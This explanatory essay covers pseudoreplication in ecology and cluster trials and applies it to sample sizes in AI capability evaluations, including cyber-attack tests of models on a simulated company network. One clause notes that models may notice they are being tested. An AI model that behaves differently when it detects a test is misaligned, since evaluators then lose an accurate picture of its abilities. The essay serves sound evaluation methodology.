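# Pseudoreplication and Cluster-Randomized Trials: Lessons for AI Capability Testing

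## What counts as one independent piece of evidence?

Pseudoreplication is the statistical error of measuring one thing many times and counting the measurements as though they came from many separate things. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named the error in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984), after reviewing 176 ecology studies. Medical researchers encountered a related error in cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole clinics or schools to treatments instead of single patients or pupils. People who test what AI models can do now face the same question of what counts as one independent piece of evidence.

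Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model can break into a computer system. The evaluator writes 10 tasks, runs the model 100 times on each, and records 500 successes. Is the sample size 1,000 or 10? The usual formula gives a 50% success rate a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 independent trials, and about 31 points with 10.

### Capability tests and inability claims

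A capability test gives an AI model one or more tasks, each with a rule for scoring success, and measures how often the model succeeds. An attempt is one run of the model at one task. The test set-up consists of the prompt, the tools, the software and the limits on time or money. Many tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of one built from software jobs that take a human professional seconds, minutes or hours.

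Developers run such tests on their own models before release, and governments also run them. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published a joint assessment of the model Kimi K3. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the error bars on the model's success rates are 95% confidence intervals, whose width depends on what the evaluators took as the sample size. Private firms do similar work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once, but none of the challenges in the hardest class of another test.

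Test results affect when companies release models and what safeguards they add. OpenAI delayed the release of Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That year, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

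In the biological weapons case, the companies were trying and failing to establish an inability claim, meaning that a model cannot do, or almost never does, a given kind of task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) words this claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". The paper calls this the simplest and best understood argument for safety and says that developers at the time largely relied on it. The argument is appealing because if a model is too weak to do harm, nobody has to show that its safeguards hold or that it will behave well.

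*Safety Cases* (2024) lays out the standard structure of the argument. A team of experts lists the ways that people using the model, or the model itself, could cause unacceptable harm. The team then designs proxy tasks that are easier to run and score, chosen so that a model unable to do them would also be unable to do the harmful thing. Developers train the model on the proxy tasks to bring out whatever ability it has, and show that it still fails. Goemans and colleagues call the step from the proxy tasks to the real activity a substitution, which requires the tasks and test conditions to represent the real world. Ten tasks can represent it poorly even if the model fails each of them a hundred times.

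*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) says governance and procurement may be informed by claims that a worrying capability is absent. According to the Singapore Consensus, tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Much of the reason has nothing to do with statistics (models may notice that they are being tested, for instance), but the question of sample size would remain even if every other difficulty were resolved.

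### Units, replicates and clusters

The terms for discussing this question are older than AI, and a baking example can explain most of them. A baker wants to know whether a new flour makes rolls rise higher than the old one. She mixes one bowl of dough with each flour, shapes 12 rolls from each bowl, bakes them and measures all 24.

The *experimental unit* is the smallest thing that can independently receive a treatment, or that a researcher can independently draw from the population a claim is about. Here it is the bowl of dough, because all 12 rolls from a bowl get the same flour. *Replicates* are independent experimental units treated alike, so the baker would have five replicates of the new flour if she mixed five bowls with it. The rolls are *subsamples*, which provide several measurements within a single unit. She has 24 measurements in total but only one replicate per flour.

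Suppose the bowl with the new flour happened to stand next to a radiator. All 12 of its rolls rise higher, and the baker credits the flour. She has made a *type I error*, which means concluding that there is an effect when there is none. Measuring the rolls more carefully would not have prevented this, and neither would shaping 40 rolls from the same dough. Researchers usually design a significance test so that a type I error happens 5% of the time when no effect exists, but this rate assumes independent errors. Hurlbert points out that without independence, the true rate is probably higher or lower than 5%, and the researcher has no way of knowing what it is.

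The 12 rolls from one bowl also form a *cluster*, a group of observations that share a source and so tend to be alike. A cluster doesn't have to be created on purpose. Four members of one family form a cluster in a study of what people eat for breakfast, and 100 attempts by one model at one task also form a cluster.

How far the baker may generalize depends on her *inference space*, the range of places, people or tasks that a claim is meant to cover. "This flour works better in my oven" covers only her oven, while "This flour works better" covers every kitchen where someone might use it. Five bowls mixed on one morning in one kitchen provide little evidence about the others.

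The last term is the *standard error*, the distance by which an average would typically miss the true value if someone repeated the whole exercise. If a pollster asks 100 strangers whether they drink coffee and asks a different 100 the next day, the two percentages will differ by a few points. For a success rate *p* from *n* independent observations, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 5 points for *p* = 50% and *n* = 100. Halving it takes four times as many observations. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average, which is how we got the margins of 3 and 31 points. The formula works only if *n* counts independent observations. A pollster who questions 25 families of four has 100 answers, but if coffee habits run in families, those answers hold less information than answers from 100 strangers.

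### Variation within a unit and between units

How much information repeated measurements add depends on where the variation lies. Statistics Done Wrong's *Pseudoreplication* gives the example of a researcher who gives a drug to 100 patients and takes each patient's blood pressure on ten days, for 1,000 readings. Averaging over ten days smooths out the daily variation in each patient's readings, but it doesn't reduce the variation between patients. If one patient has inherited low blood pressure, it affects all ten of that patient's readings.

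Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, carried the same reasoning over to tests of language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) then splits into two parts. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each, it equals

(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / *K*) / *n*.

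The number of tasks divides both terms, but *K* divides only the second. Miller assumes that the model's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, which makes the variance between tasks 1/12 and the average variance within a task 1/6. For a test with 10 tasks, the formula then gives the following results.

| Attempts at each of the 10 tasks | Part of the variance from differences between attempts at the same task | Part of the variance from differences between tasks | Standard error of the average success rate |
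|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0167 | 0.0083 | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0083 | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0083 | 9.2 points |
| No limit | 0 | 0.0083 | 9.1 points |

Going from one attempt per task to ten reduces the standard error a good deal. The next 90 attempts at each task, 900 runs in all, reduce it by less than one point. Using the same 1,000 runs on 100 tasks with ten attempts each would have lowered it to 3.2 points.

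An evaluator who pools all 1,000 attempts and treats them as independent will report a standard error of 1.6 points when the true one is 9.2. Under Miller's assumption about difficulty, a "95%" confidence interval built that way would miss the true success rate nearly three-quarters of the time. Miller rejects the pooled calculation because several answers to one question are not independent draws.

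The even spread of difficulty is a simplifying assumption, and difficulty in real tests can vary much more or much less. The evaluator's overall score of 50% could come from either extreme. If the model succeeded in 50 of the 100 runs at every task, the tasks are interchangeable, all the variation lies within them, and a sample size of 1,000 is about right. If it succeeded every time at five tasks and never at the other five, the other 990 runs only repeated the result of the first attempt at each task, and the sample size is 10.

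A similar contrast appears in real data. In February 2026 NIST published a set of statistical methods for AI tests. Its announcement, *New Report*, compares two groups of questions from one benchmark: word problems about small tables, and puzzles about whether an argument is logically valid. The language models in the study averaged about 83% on both. On the table problems, a model's results were usually consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more from question to question. The reverse was true of the logic puzzles. An evaluator would therefore learn more from a hundred further attempts at each logic puzzle than from a hundred at each table problem.

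### The claim decides the unit

The data alone don't determine which count is right, because that also depends on the claim. In an example from Hurlbert, a researcher wants to know whether oak leaves rot faster than maple leaves on a lake bed in one metre of water. The researcher fills eight mesh bags with each kind and scatters all 16 at random over one small plot. This is a valid test of whether the two species rot at different speeds at that spot. To compare them along the whole one-metre depth line, the researcher has to place the bags at two or more points picked at random along it. To compare them across a class of lakes, the researcher has to spread the bags over a random sample of such lakes. The bags and leaves stay the same, but the experimental unit changes from a bag to a place to a lake as the claim widens.

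NIST makes the same distinction for AI. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider confidence interval because the test contains only some of those questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. These results are compatible because the two measures cover different sets of questions.

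So the evaluator who ran 100 attempts at each of 10 tasks has to say what the result is supposed to show. If the claim is that the model solves these 10 tasks about half the time, the attempts are the units, and 1,000 of them are enough to estimate the rate to within a few percentage points. If the claim is about the whole domain of tasks from which those 10 came, the tasks are the units. Inability claims are nearly always of this second kind. For example, evaluators test whether a model can break into a test network because they are worried about networks outside the test.

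AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest to date, and set several OpenAI models to attack it with their safeguards against hacking switched off. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that those two models broke in on every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 attempts out of 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). These successes are strong evidence that the model can defeat this network, and even one would have shown that it is possible. But they all come from one network, which is a single data point for estimating how often the model would defeat well-defended company networks in general. Thesis9 adds that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. If the mistake was there in all 12 runs, another hundred runs would not have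 averaged it away. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol likewise show that it could not beat Zero Energy under those conditions, but not what it could do to a different network.

Ecologists and medical researchers met this problem early because repeating a measurement costs little in both fields, while adding another pond or clinic costs a lot. Similarly, in AI testing, another attempt costs much less than another task. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, compares five months of work on the Zero Energy network with the quickest successful attack on it, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Long runs on an earlier AISI network cost between $1.19 and about $85 each, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. An evaluator with a little money left can therefore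 buy dozens more attempts, but not a second network.

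## What is pseudoreplication, and how did ecologists commit it?

Many ecologists treated one pond or field, left another untreated and took many samples from each, which saved the cost of using more ponds or fields. They then applied statistical tests that assume every sample comes from a separate pond or field. Hurlbert (1993) recalled in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* first noticing the pattern in the early 1970s, while reviewing research on pesticides in lakes and other waters. Hurlbert gave a talk on the subject in March 1981. The ecologist Nelson Hairston, who heard it and later handled the written version as a journal editor, remembered some of the audience "squirming in embarrassment". One of the two reviewers found nothing new in the paper and suggested cutting its 90 pages to a letter, but Hairston accepted it. Hurlbert had named the studies that made this mistake,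 including Hurlbert's own from 1971, whereas earlier critics had avoided naming any.

In that paper Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as "testing for treatment effects with an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". An error term is the estimate of random variation against which a significance test measures a difference. Suppose a fertilized pond holds 10 units more algae than an unfertilized one. Whether 10 units is a lot depends on how much unfertilized ponds differ from each other. A researcher with only these two ponds can't know that, so she compares the 10 units with the differences between jars of water from the same pond. Jars from one pond are usually more alike than different ponds are, so even an ordinary difference between ponds will look large by comparison.

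The mistake is to combine this design with a significance test on the jars. Taking 20 jars from each pond is good practice, because it gives a more precise figure for each pond. Hurlbert also does not object to every experiment that treats only one pond. He advises averaging the samples from each experimental unit and analysing only the averages. More elaborate methods that keep the individual samples are no better at detecting a treatment effect and are easier to get wrong. With one pond per treatment, averaging leaves two numbers, which are too few for any test.

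### One spot on a depth line

Hurlbert divides experiments into two classes. A *mensurative* experiment measures something at different places or times and changes nothing, as when a researcher compares the number of insects in two valleys. A *manipulative* experiment imposes two or more treatments on different experimental units, and the researcher could assign treatments to units at random. Pseudoreplication occurs in both classes. Hurlbert's leaf-bag example from the previous section shows how it arises in a mensurative experiment.

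Suppose an ecologist wants to know how fast maple leaves rot one metre deep in a lake. She fills eight nylon bags with leaves, puts them all at one spot on the one-metre depth line, and after a month works out how much organic matter each bag has lost. The average of the eight is a good estimate for that spot but a poor one for the whole one-metre line, because the bags provide no information on how the rate varies from point to point. If a stream enters the lake there, it affects all eight bags.

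Next she wants to know whether leaves rot at a different speed at ten metres. She puts another eight bags at one spot on the ten-metre line, and a test shows a significant difference between the two sets. Hurlbert's central point is that this test is legitimate evidence that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths differ, since two spots on the same line might have differed just as much. She wants to draw a conclusion about two whole depth lines, but she has sampled only one spot on each.

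To compare the depths, she could place the bags singly at eight random points on each line, in pairs at four points, or in fours at two points. The points are the experimental units, and Hurlbert regards the bags only as measuring instruments. These layouts therefore give her eight, four or two replicates per depth, although each uses 16 bags.

### A herbicide that does nothing

Hurlbert illustrates the mistake with an imaginary field of beetles and a herbicide that has no effect on them. A researcher who doesn't know this divides the field into two halves that look the same, but one averages 52 beetles per square metre and the other 50. Within each half, the count per square metre has a variance of 64, which is a standard deviation of 8. The researcher sprays one half, waits 48 hours, counts the beetles in *n* squares of each half and runs a t test, which divides the difference between the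 two averages by its standard error.

Here the standard error is √(64/*n* + 64/*n*). With 10 squares in each half it is 3.6 beetles, so the test usually misses the true gap of 2 beetles. With 300 squares it is 0.65 beetles, and the test usually detects the same gap. Each time the test is significant, the researcher wrongly concludes that the herbicide affected the beetles, which is a type I error.

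A better design needs no more counting. The researcher divides the whole field into 4-by-4-metre plots, randomly picks *n* to spray and another *n* to leave unsprayed, and counts one square metre in each. The table compares the two designs.

| Squares counted per treatment (*n*) | Standard error of the difference between the two halves | True gap of 2 beetles, in standard errors | False positives with two halves | False positives with random plots |
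|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 beetles | 0.3 | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 3.6 beetles | 0.6 | 9% | 5% |
| 30 | 2.1 beetles | 1.0 | 16% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.1 beetles | 1.8 | 42% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.65 beetles | 3.1 | 86% | 5% |

(Hurlbert reports 88% for 300 squares, slightly more than the standard power formula gives.) With random plots, the sprayed and unsprayed groups also differ by chance, but that difference shrinks at the same rate as the standard error as the researcher adds plots. With two halves, the gap of 2 beetles is fixed and only the standard error shrinks, so extra counting makes her more certain of a false conclusion. The test does become more likely to detect the real difference between the halves, but she can't learn the herbicide's effect from only two halves of a field.

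This is *simple pseudoreplication*, in which each treatment has one experimental unit and the researcher counts several samples from it as replicates. Many ecologists defended the design by sampling both units before the treatment and finding no significant difference. Hurlbert replies that two fields or ponds probably differ in every measurable property, and that a test misses the difference only when there are too few samples. In the beetle field, a researcher who counts the beetles in 10 squares in each half before spraying will find no significant difference 91% of the time. If she also counts 300 squares in each half after spraying, she has about a 78% chance of finding no significant difference before and an "effect" of the herbicide after.

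Hurlbert uses the same reasoning to tell real replicates from subsamples. If researchers tested for a difference before applying any treatment, taking more subsamples would push the chance of a significant result towards certainty, while adding independent units assigned at random would leave it at 5%.

Researchers on an expensive programme in the 1970s overestimated how similar their experimental units were. The Controlled Ecosystem Pollution Experiment tested pollutants on sea life inside plastic bags hung in the ocean, the largest of which held 1,700 cubic metres of water. The researchers had followed four unpolluted bags for 30 days and judged them similar enough that they could attribute later differences to the pollutants. Hurlbert re-examined their published graphs and found that by day 15, the amount of phytoplankton (microscopic drifting algae) in the four bags ranged from 457 to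 2,290 units, a fivefold difference under the same treatment. If the bags had been as alike as the researchers implied, two per treatment would have been enough. The team mostly refrained from significance tests, so by Hurlbert's definition only one of its 19 reports contained pseudoreplication. The others had weak evidence but didn't present it as stronger than it was.

Units that start out similar may not stay similar, either. The ecologist Robert Whittaker set up indoor aquaria under supposedly identical conditions and found that early differences between them usually grew. He called this "aquarium individuality".

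### Repeated dates and error bars

Samples from one unit can also be spread over time. Suppose a researcher fertilizes one pond, leaves another alone, and measures the algae in both every week for ten weeks. If she then runs a test that treats the ten dates as replicates, she commits what Hurlbert calls *temporal pseudoreplication*. A pond with a lot of algae in week three will probably have a lot in week four, and anything that made the two ponds different from the start affects all ten comparisons.

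Measuring a unit repeatedly is often useful, for example to see how quickly a treatment starts to work. The mistake is counting each date's measurement as an independent replicate of the treatment.

A paper can also contain the error without a significance test. Some ecologists reported averages for one treated plot and one untreated plot, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap, and then discussed the effect of the treatment. They had calculated each interval from samples within a single plot. Hurlbert calls this *implicit pseudoreplication* if the researchers treat the gap between the intervals as a significance test and don't warn that their data can't support one. He recommends reporting standard deviations instead. A standard deviation describes how much the samples vary and doesn't shrink towards zero as more samples are taken, so readers are less likely to mistake it for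 the uncertainty about a treatment's effect.

### Foxes and voles

Some researchers did have replicates but pooled the samples from all of them, which discarded the information about how much the replicates differed. Hurlbert calls this *sacrificial pseudoreplication*, and it was only slightly less common than the simple kind.

Hurlbert illustrates this with an invented experiment on whether foxes change the sex ratio of voles, which are small rodents. A researcher picks four one-hectare plots in a large field where foxes hunt, puts fox-proof fences around two of them, and traps voles a month later. (The description puts the fences around plots A1 and A2, while the printed table labels those plots as the ones with foxes. The arithmetic is the same either way.)

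| Plot | Males | Females | Share of males |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, fenced | 22 | 13 | 63% |
| A2, fenced | 9 | 7 | 56% |
| B1, open | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| B2, open | 97 | 130 | 43% |
| A1 and A2 pooled | 31 | 20 | 61% |
| B1 and B2 pooled | 112 | 140 | 44% |

The researcher pools the plots and runs a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both groups had the same share of males. Of all 303 voles, 143 (47%) are male, so we would expect about 24 males among the 51 voles from the fenced plots. She caught 31. With the usual correction for small counts, chi-square comes to 3.91. This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so she concludes that foxes affect the sex ratio.

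But she put fences around plots, so the plots are the experimental units, and she has two per treatment. The correct test uses four numbers, the share of males in each plot. The fenced plots average 59.6% and the open plots 51.4%, a gap of 8.2 points. The standard error of that gap, estimated from how much plots with the same treatment differ, is 9.2 points. This gives t = 0.89 with 2 degrees of freedom (four plots minus two averages) and P = 0.47. If foxes had no effect at all, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly half the time. With plots this variable, the gap would have to be about 40 points to be significant. Hurlbert concedes that a test on two plots per treatment has little power, but it won't mislead anyone.

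Pooling went wrong partly because one plot, B2, supplied 227 of the 303 voles, and its share of males was out of line with the other three plots. Catching more voles in B2 gives a more precise figure for that plot, but it doesn't make B2 a better guide than B1 to open plots generally. The pooled figure of 44% nevertheless gives B2 nine times the weight of B1. The chi-square test also assumes that the voles are independent of each other, and voles from the same plot are not. By testing voles instead of plots, the researcher has implicitly changed the experimental unit, which also changes the hypothesis.

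The two open plots in the table received the same treatment, but their shares of males differ by 17 points. That is slightly more than the 16-point pooled difference between the treatments, which was significant in the chi-square test.

### Testing first and pooling afterwards

Before pooling, the researcher in the example tested whether plots with the same treatment differed significantly from each other, a precaution several real ecologists had also taken. Chi-square was 0.019 for the fenced plots and 2.06 for the open plots. Neither is significant, so she felt free to pool. In one real study, the author pooled the replicates unless they were "quite different", in which case they were treated separately.

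Hurlbert rejects this procedure altogether. Two plots are never identical, so we know they differ without testing. A nonsignificant result means only that the sample was too small to reveal the difference. Plot B1 yielded 25 voles, so few that the test would miss a true gap of 17 points more often than it would detect one.

The protection is weak. Suppose foxes have no effect, and the true share of males varies from plot to plot with a standard deviation of 5 points. The researcher has two plots per treatment and catches 50 voles in each. Catching only 50 adds chance variation with a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, so the observed shares have a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. The pooled test allows only for the 7.1, so it gives a significant result about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

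Both pairs of plots pass the preliminary test in about 79% of such experiments, and the pooled test still gives a false positive in 11% of those. The check doesn't help because the difference between two plots' results doesn't show how far their average is from the true value. Two plots can have similar results that are both too high. With 200 voles per plot, the false positive rate rises to 26%, and more than half the experiments still pass the check.

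The six recent studies that Hurlbert cites for sacrificial pseudoreplication all had two replicates per treatment. Valid tests would have found fewer significant differences, or none. Two plots per treatment made the experiments look replicated, but gave researchers little chance of a significant result unless they treated each animal as a replicate.

### Keeping the treatments mixed

Having enough units doesn't help if all the units given one treatment are in one place. Suppose the researcher with the leaf bags wants to compare maple leaves with oak leaves at the same depth. She scatters eight bags of maple over a plot of half a square metre, and eight bags of oak over an identical-looking plot next to it. She can learn only whether maple leaves in one plot rot at a different speed from oak leaves in the other. She could just as easily have mixed all 16 bags over one plot, which Hurlbert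 calls *interspersion*. Researchers can't intersperse two depths, because each place has a fixed depth, but Hurlbert holds that they must always intersperse treatments they impose themselves.

The idea is much older than Hurlbert's word for it. In 1849 the chemist James Johnston advised farmers to set plots with the same treatment far apart, because otherwise the effect of a patch of good soil or extra sunshine could be mistaken for the effect of a fertilizer, as Parolini (2014) describes in *The Emergence of Modern Statistics in Agricultural Science*.

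Groups can differ from the start, but something may also happen to one of them during the experiment. Hurlbert uses the term *nondemonic intrusion* for the effect of chance events on an experiment in progress. For example, an animal may die, a heater may fail, or someone may contaminate a tank. Most such events are tiny and go unnoticed. They cause trouble when they affect the units of only one treatment, but not when they affect every unit, as a change in the weather does.

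In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher sets up eight aquaria of plankton in a row on a laboratory bench. She adds the insecticide DDT to the four on the left and keeps the four on the right as controls. Somebody then leaves an uncapped bottle of formaldehyde at the right-hand end, and the fumes harm the plankton there. Unaware of the bottle, she concludes that DDT stimulates photosynthesis.

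Suppose that every aquarium would have given a reading of 50, but the fumes reduce the four nearest the bottle to 40. If all four are controls, the treated group averages 50 and the control group 40, with no variation inside either group, and the evidence for an effect looks overwhelming. If the researcher had alternated the treatments along the bench, each group would have contained two aquaria at 50 and two at 40. Both groups would average 45, with no false effect, but each would have a standard deviation of nearly 6, which would make a real effect of 5 points hard to detect. Interspersion turns an error that favours one treatment into noise that is visible in the data, but it makes the experiment less sensitive.

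Putting each treatment in its own room is worse than putting each at its own end of a bench. Temperature studies often used one room at 10°C and another at 25°C, and such rooms also differ in lighting and airborne chemicals. A spill in one room affects every tank in it about equally, so the tanks still give similar results and the data contain no sign of the spill.

A single accident can affect every replicate of a treatment even when units of different treatments stand side by side. Hurlbert describes two sets of aquaria that alternate along a bench, with all the tanks of one treatment connected to one filter or heater and all the tanks of the other treatment to another. If one of these devices fails, it affects every tank in that treatment at once. To avoid this, the researcher can give each tank its own equipment or connect all the tanks of both treatments to the same system.

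Interspersion doesn't protect against errors that come with the treatment itself. In Hurlbert's example, a researcher uses fences to keep foxes out of some fields, and hawks hunt from the fence posts. The researcher then mistakes the effect of the hawks' hunting for an effect of keeping foxes out. Fencing more fields wouldn't help, because hawks would use those fences too. Hurlbert calls this *demonic intrusion* and lists "eternal vigilance" among the remedies.

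### Randomization and its limits

Researchers usually get interspersion by assigning treatments at random. The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out why in the 1920s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (Fisher, 1925) explained that the fertility of a field varies in complicated patterns, and that a regular arrangement of plots may match the pattern. The differences between plots treated alike would then no longer show how much plots treated differently would vary by chance, and the test would be worthless. To assign five treatments to 20 strips of land, Fisher shuffled 20 cards and set them out in their shuffled order.

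With few units, random assignment can put all the units of one treatment at one end of a row and all the units of the other at the opposite end. With four units per treatment, this happens in two of the 70 possible arrangements, or about 3% of the time. The chance is 10% with three units per treatment and a third with two. Hurlbert suggests rejecting such a layout and drawing again, or dividing the units into neighbouring pairs and assigning one of each pair to each treatment.

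Fisher would have objected to drawing again, because it changes the probability of a type I error by an unknown amount. William Gosset, who published as "Student", disagreed with Fisher about this until Gosset's death in 1937 and preferred regular, balanced layouts. Hurlbert sides largely with Gosset. The 5% rate is an average over all the layouts the shuffle could have produced, but an experimenter normally uses only one. If fertility changes gradually across the field, the error rate is above 5% for a layout with clumped treatments and below 5% for a well-mixed one. Nobody can calculate the rate for the layout actually used. Hurlbert would rather have an unknown rate that is probably below 5% than an exact average that may not apply. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, also thinks Gosset was right about the planting method he and Fisher argued about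 most.

### Fisher's potatoes

Fisher had made the mistake too. In *Studies in crop variation. II. The manurial response of different potato varieties*, Fisher and Mackenzie (1923) reported a trial of 12 potato varieties with three kinds of potassium treatment, with and without farmyard manure. They began by saying that researchers often underestimate the error of field experiments. According to Speed, the paper contained the first published table of the analysis of variance, a method now standard in many sciences that divides the total variation in the data into parts due to different causes.

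Other people had designed the trial, and they had put all the manure on one half of the land. Hurlbert points out that this left one experimental unit with manure and one without, so the potato plots within each half were only subsamples for testing manure. Fisher tested for an effect of manure anyway and found none, but the layout could not show whether there was one. Poorer soil in the manured half could have hidden a real benefit, so pseudoreplication can produce a false "no effect" as well as a false effect. Cochran (1980), in *Fisher and the Analysis of Variance*, says that the analysis is wrong and that Fisher did not yet fully understand the method or the role of randomization.

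Fisher soon saw the problem, perhaps after comments from Gosset. Speed notes that nine days after the journal received the paper, Gosset wrote to ask Fisher which error to use when comparing crop varieties. In the 1925 book, Fisher analysed the potato data again but used only the manured half. According to Hurlbert, he mentioned neither the other half nor the original analysis there. In the same book, Fisher gave the rule that the trial had broken, that researchers must apply every treatment at least twice so that they can judge the differences between treatments against the differences between replicates.

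In 1930 Fisher and his colleague John Wishart wrote that nobody would now dream of testing a treatment by comparing one treated plot with one untreated plot. Hurlbert opened the 1984 paper with that sentence, then showed how many ecologists were still making such comparisons.

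## When can unreplicated evidence still support a claim?

Hurlbert wrote in 1984 that the most common type of controlled experiment in field ecology had a single unit per treatment, and called this "neither surprising nor bad". Researchers often can't replicate a whole lake or river, and one unit per treatment may be enough if they expect a very large effect or need only a rough estimate. He cited two unreplicated projects as models. At Hubbard Brook in New Hampshire, researchers cut down the forest in a watershed, applied herbicide and measured the effect on nutrients. In Canada, researchers fertilized entire lakes. Both groups used almost no significance tests, but Hurlbert found the effects convincing and thought that tests would not have made the conclusions any firmer.

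He objected to the significance tests on such experiments, because the tests gave tentative conclusions "an unmerited veneer of rigor". For the next three decades, ecologists argued about when one unit is enough and which statistics a researcher may report with it.

### Scale before replication

In *Logic of experiments in ecology* (2001), the ecologist Lauri Oksanen argued that the word "pseudoreplication" stigmatized a reasonable way of testing predictions about large systems. He first argued that a researcher who insists on replicates usually has to make the experiment smaller or shorter, and that competing hypotheses may predict the same result at the smaller scale. In that case, more replicates won't help her choose between them.

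For example, researchers let voles graze on forest plants in a greenhouse. The voles lost weight only after they had eaten most of their presumed food plants, so the plants were edible. But some ecologists think that wild plants build up defences when animals graze on them. The experiment could not test this, because the voles grazed so heavily in the small space that they might have overwhelmed any defence.

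Oksanen suggested treating one unit and replicating only the controls as a compromise when the treatment is the expensive part. Suppose five untreated plots contain 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 voles, and a researcher keeps predators out of a sixth plot picked at random. Given the variation among the untreated plots, the sixth differs significantly if it has more than about 15.8 voles or fewer than 6.2. If it has 25, the treatment probably had an effect. But one treated plot gives no information about variation among treated plots, so the test can't show whether keeping predators out raises the average number of voles or only makes the number vary more from plot to plot. The researcher has to settle this from what she knows about voles.

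### Replication afterwards

Oksanen's second argument was that replication can come later. Other researchers can repeat an experiment elsewhere, and a meta-analysis can then statistically combine the results of the separate studies. Suppose a grant agency can pay for eight lakes. It could fund one experiment with four treated and four untreated lakes in one district, or four experiments in different districts, each with one treated and one untreated lake. Oksanen preferred the four experiments because the results would depend less on the peculiarities of one district.

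Hurlbert, in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* (2004), answered that a meta-analysis of very noisy estimates gives a noisy result and involves many subjective decisions. He knew of none in ecology that had produced a significant new insight. He added that an expensive experiment is a chance to measure many things besides the one the theory predicts, and that without replicates the data on those other things will be inconclusive.

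If the four teams followed the same procedure and all published their results, their lakes would form four pairs, each with one treated and one untreated lake. These pairs would be replicates by Hurlbert's own standard. So the proposal depends on whether separate teams can coordinate this closely and whether journals will publish a study of two lakes.

### A prediction about every system

The third argument came from the philosophy of science. Oksanen held that basic science advances by deducing predictions from a hypothesis and trying to refute them. Each prediction covers every system of a certain kind, for example "if predators disappear from any productive grassland, the plants will change drastically". In Oksanen's words, "What applies to all must apply to any." A researcher can therefore pick two systems, randomly assign one to the treatment and keep the other as a control. If the treated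 system doesn't change as predicted, the hypothesis is false, at least in its original form. If only the treated system changes, the evidence supports the hypothesis. If both change, the experiment has failed, because something other than the treatment probably caused the change.

This argument is stronger for refuting a hypothesis than for confirming one. A single exception refutes a statement about all grasslands, just as one success refutes the claim that an AI model cannot do a task. But a single grassland that behaves as predicted doesn't show how many others would. Oksanen also agreed that replication is logically necessary when the ordinary variation between places is large enough to hide the predicted effect, which is the case in much of ecology.

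### Statistics for an unreplicated experiment

Oksanen wanted researchers to report inferential statistics, such as confidence intervals and significance tests, even without replicates. He called leaving them out "rudeness towards the reader", who needs to know how well the samples represent each of the two lakes. He compared it to refusing to use a trail because it ends a bit short of the destination.

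He expressed the rest of the distance as a formula. Let *p*ₑ be the probability that sampling error produced the observed difference, and *p*ₗ the probability that some local factor other than the treatment did. The probability of getting the difference without any treatment effect is then

*p*₀ = *p*ₑ + *p*ₗ − *p*ₑ*p*ₗ.

A researcher can calculate *p*ₑ from her samples, but she has to judge *p*ₗ from her knowledge of the system. If *p*ₑ is 0.05 and *p*ₗ is 0.2, *p*₀ is 0.24. If she takes enough samples to reduce *p*ₑ to 0.001, *p*₀ is still 0.2008. So, as Hurlbert argued, extra samples can't make up for having one unit per treatment. Someone who reports *p*ₑ as the significance of a treatment effect has assumed that *p*ₗ is zero.

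Oksanen thought that a researcher could justify a low *p*ₗ by comparing the two places before and after the treatment. Hurlbert had discussed a similar plan for studying factory waste in a river, in which researchers sample upstream and downstream before and after the discharge begins. He approved of the sampling but objected to a significance test of whether the difference between the two stretches had changed, since such differences change over time even without a discharge. The result may also depend on how one measures the difference. Suppose there are 100 mayflies upstream and 50 downstream, and in a good year both numbers double. The gap grows from 50 to 100, but the ratio stays the same. Hurlbert recommended graphs and tables showing the averages and variability of the data.

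### What each side conceded

In 2004, Hurlbert objected mainly to the claim that one treated and one untreated system can confirm a theory. Even if the treatment does nothing, a test with enough samples will almost certainly find a significant difference between two lakes, as in the beetle field. If the researcher chose the treated lake at random, the difference has a 50% chance of being in the direction the theory predicts. She would then "confirm" a false theory half the time, compared with 2.5% for a valid test at the 5% level.

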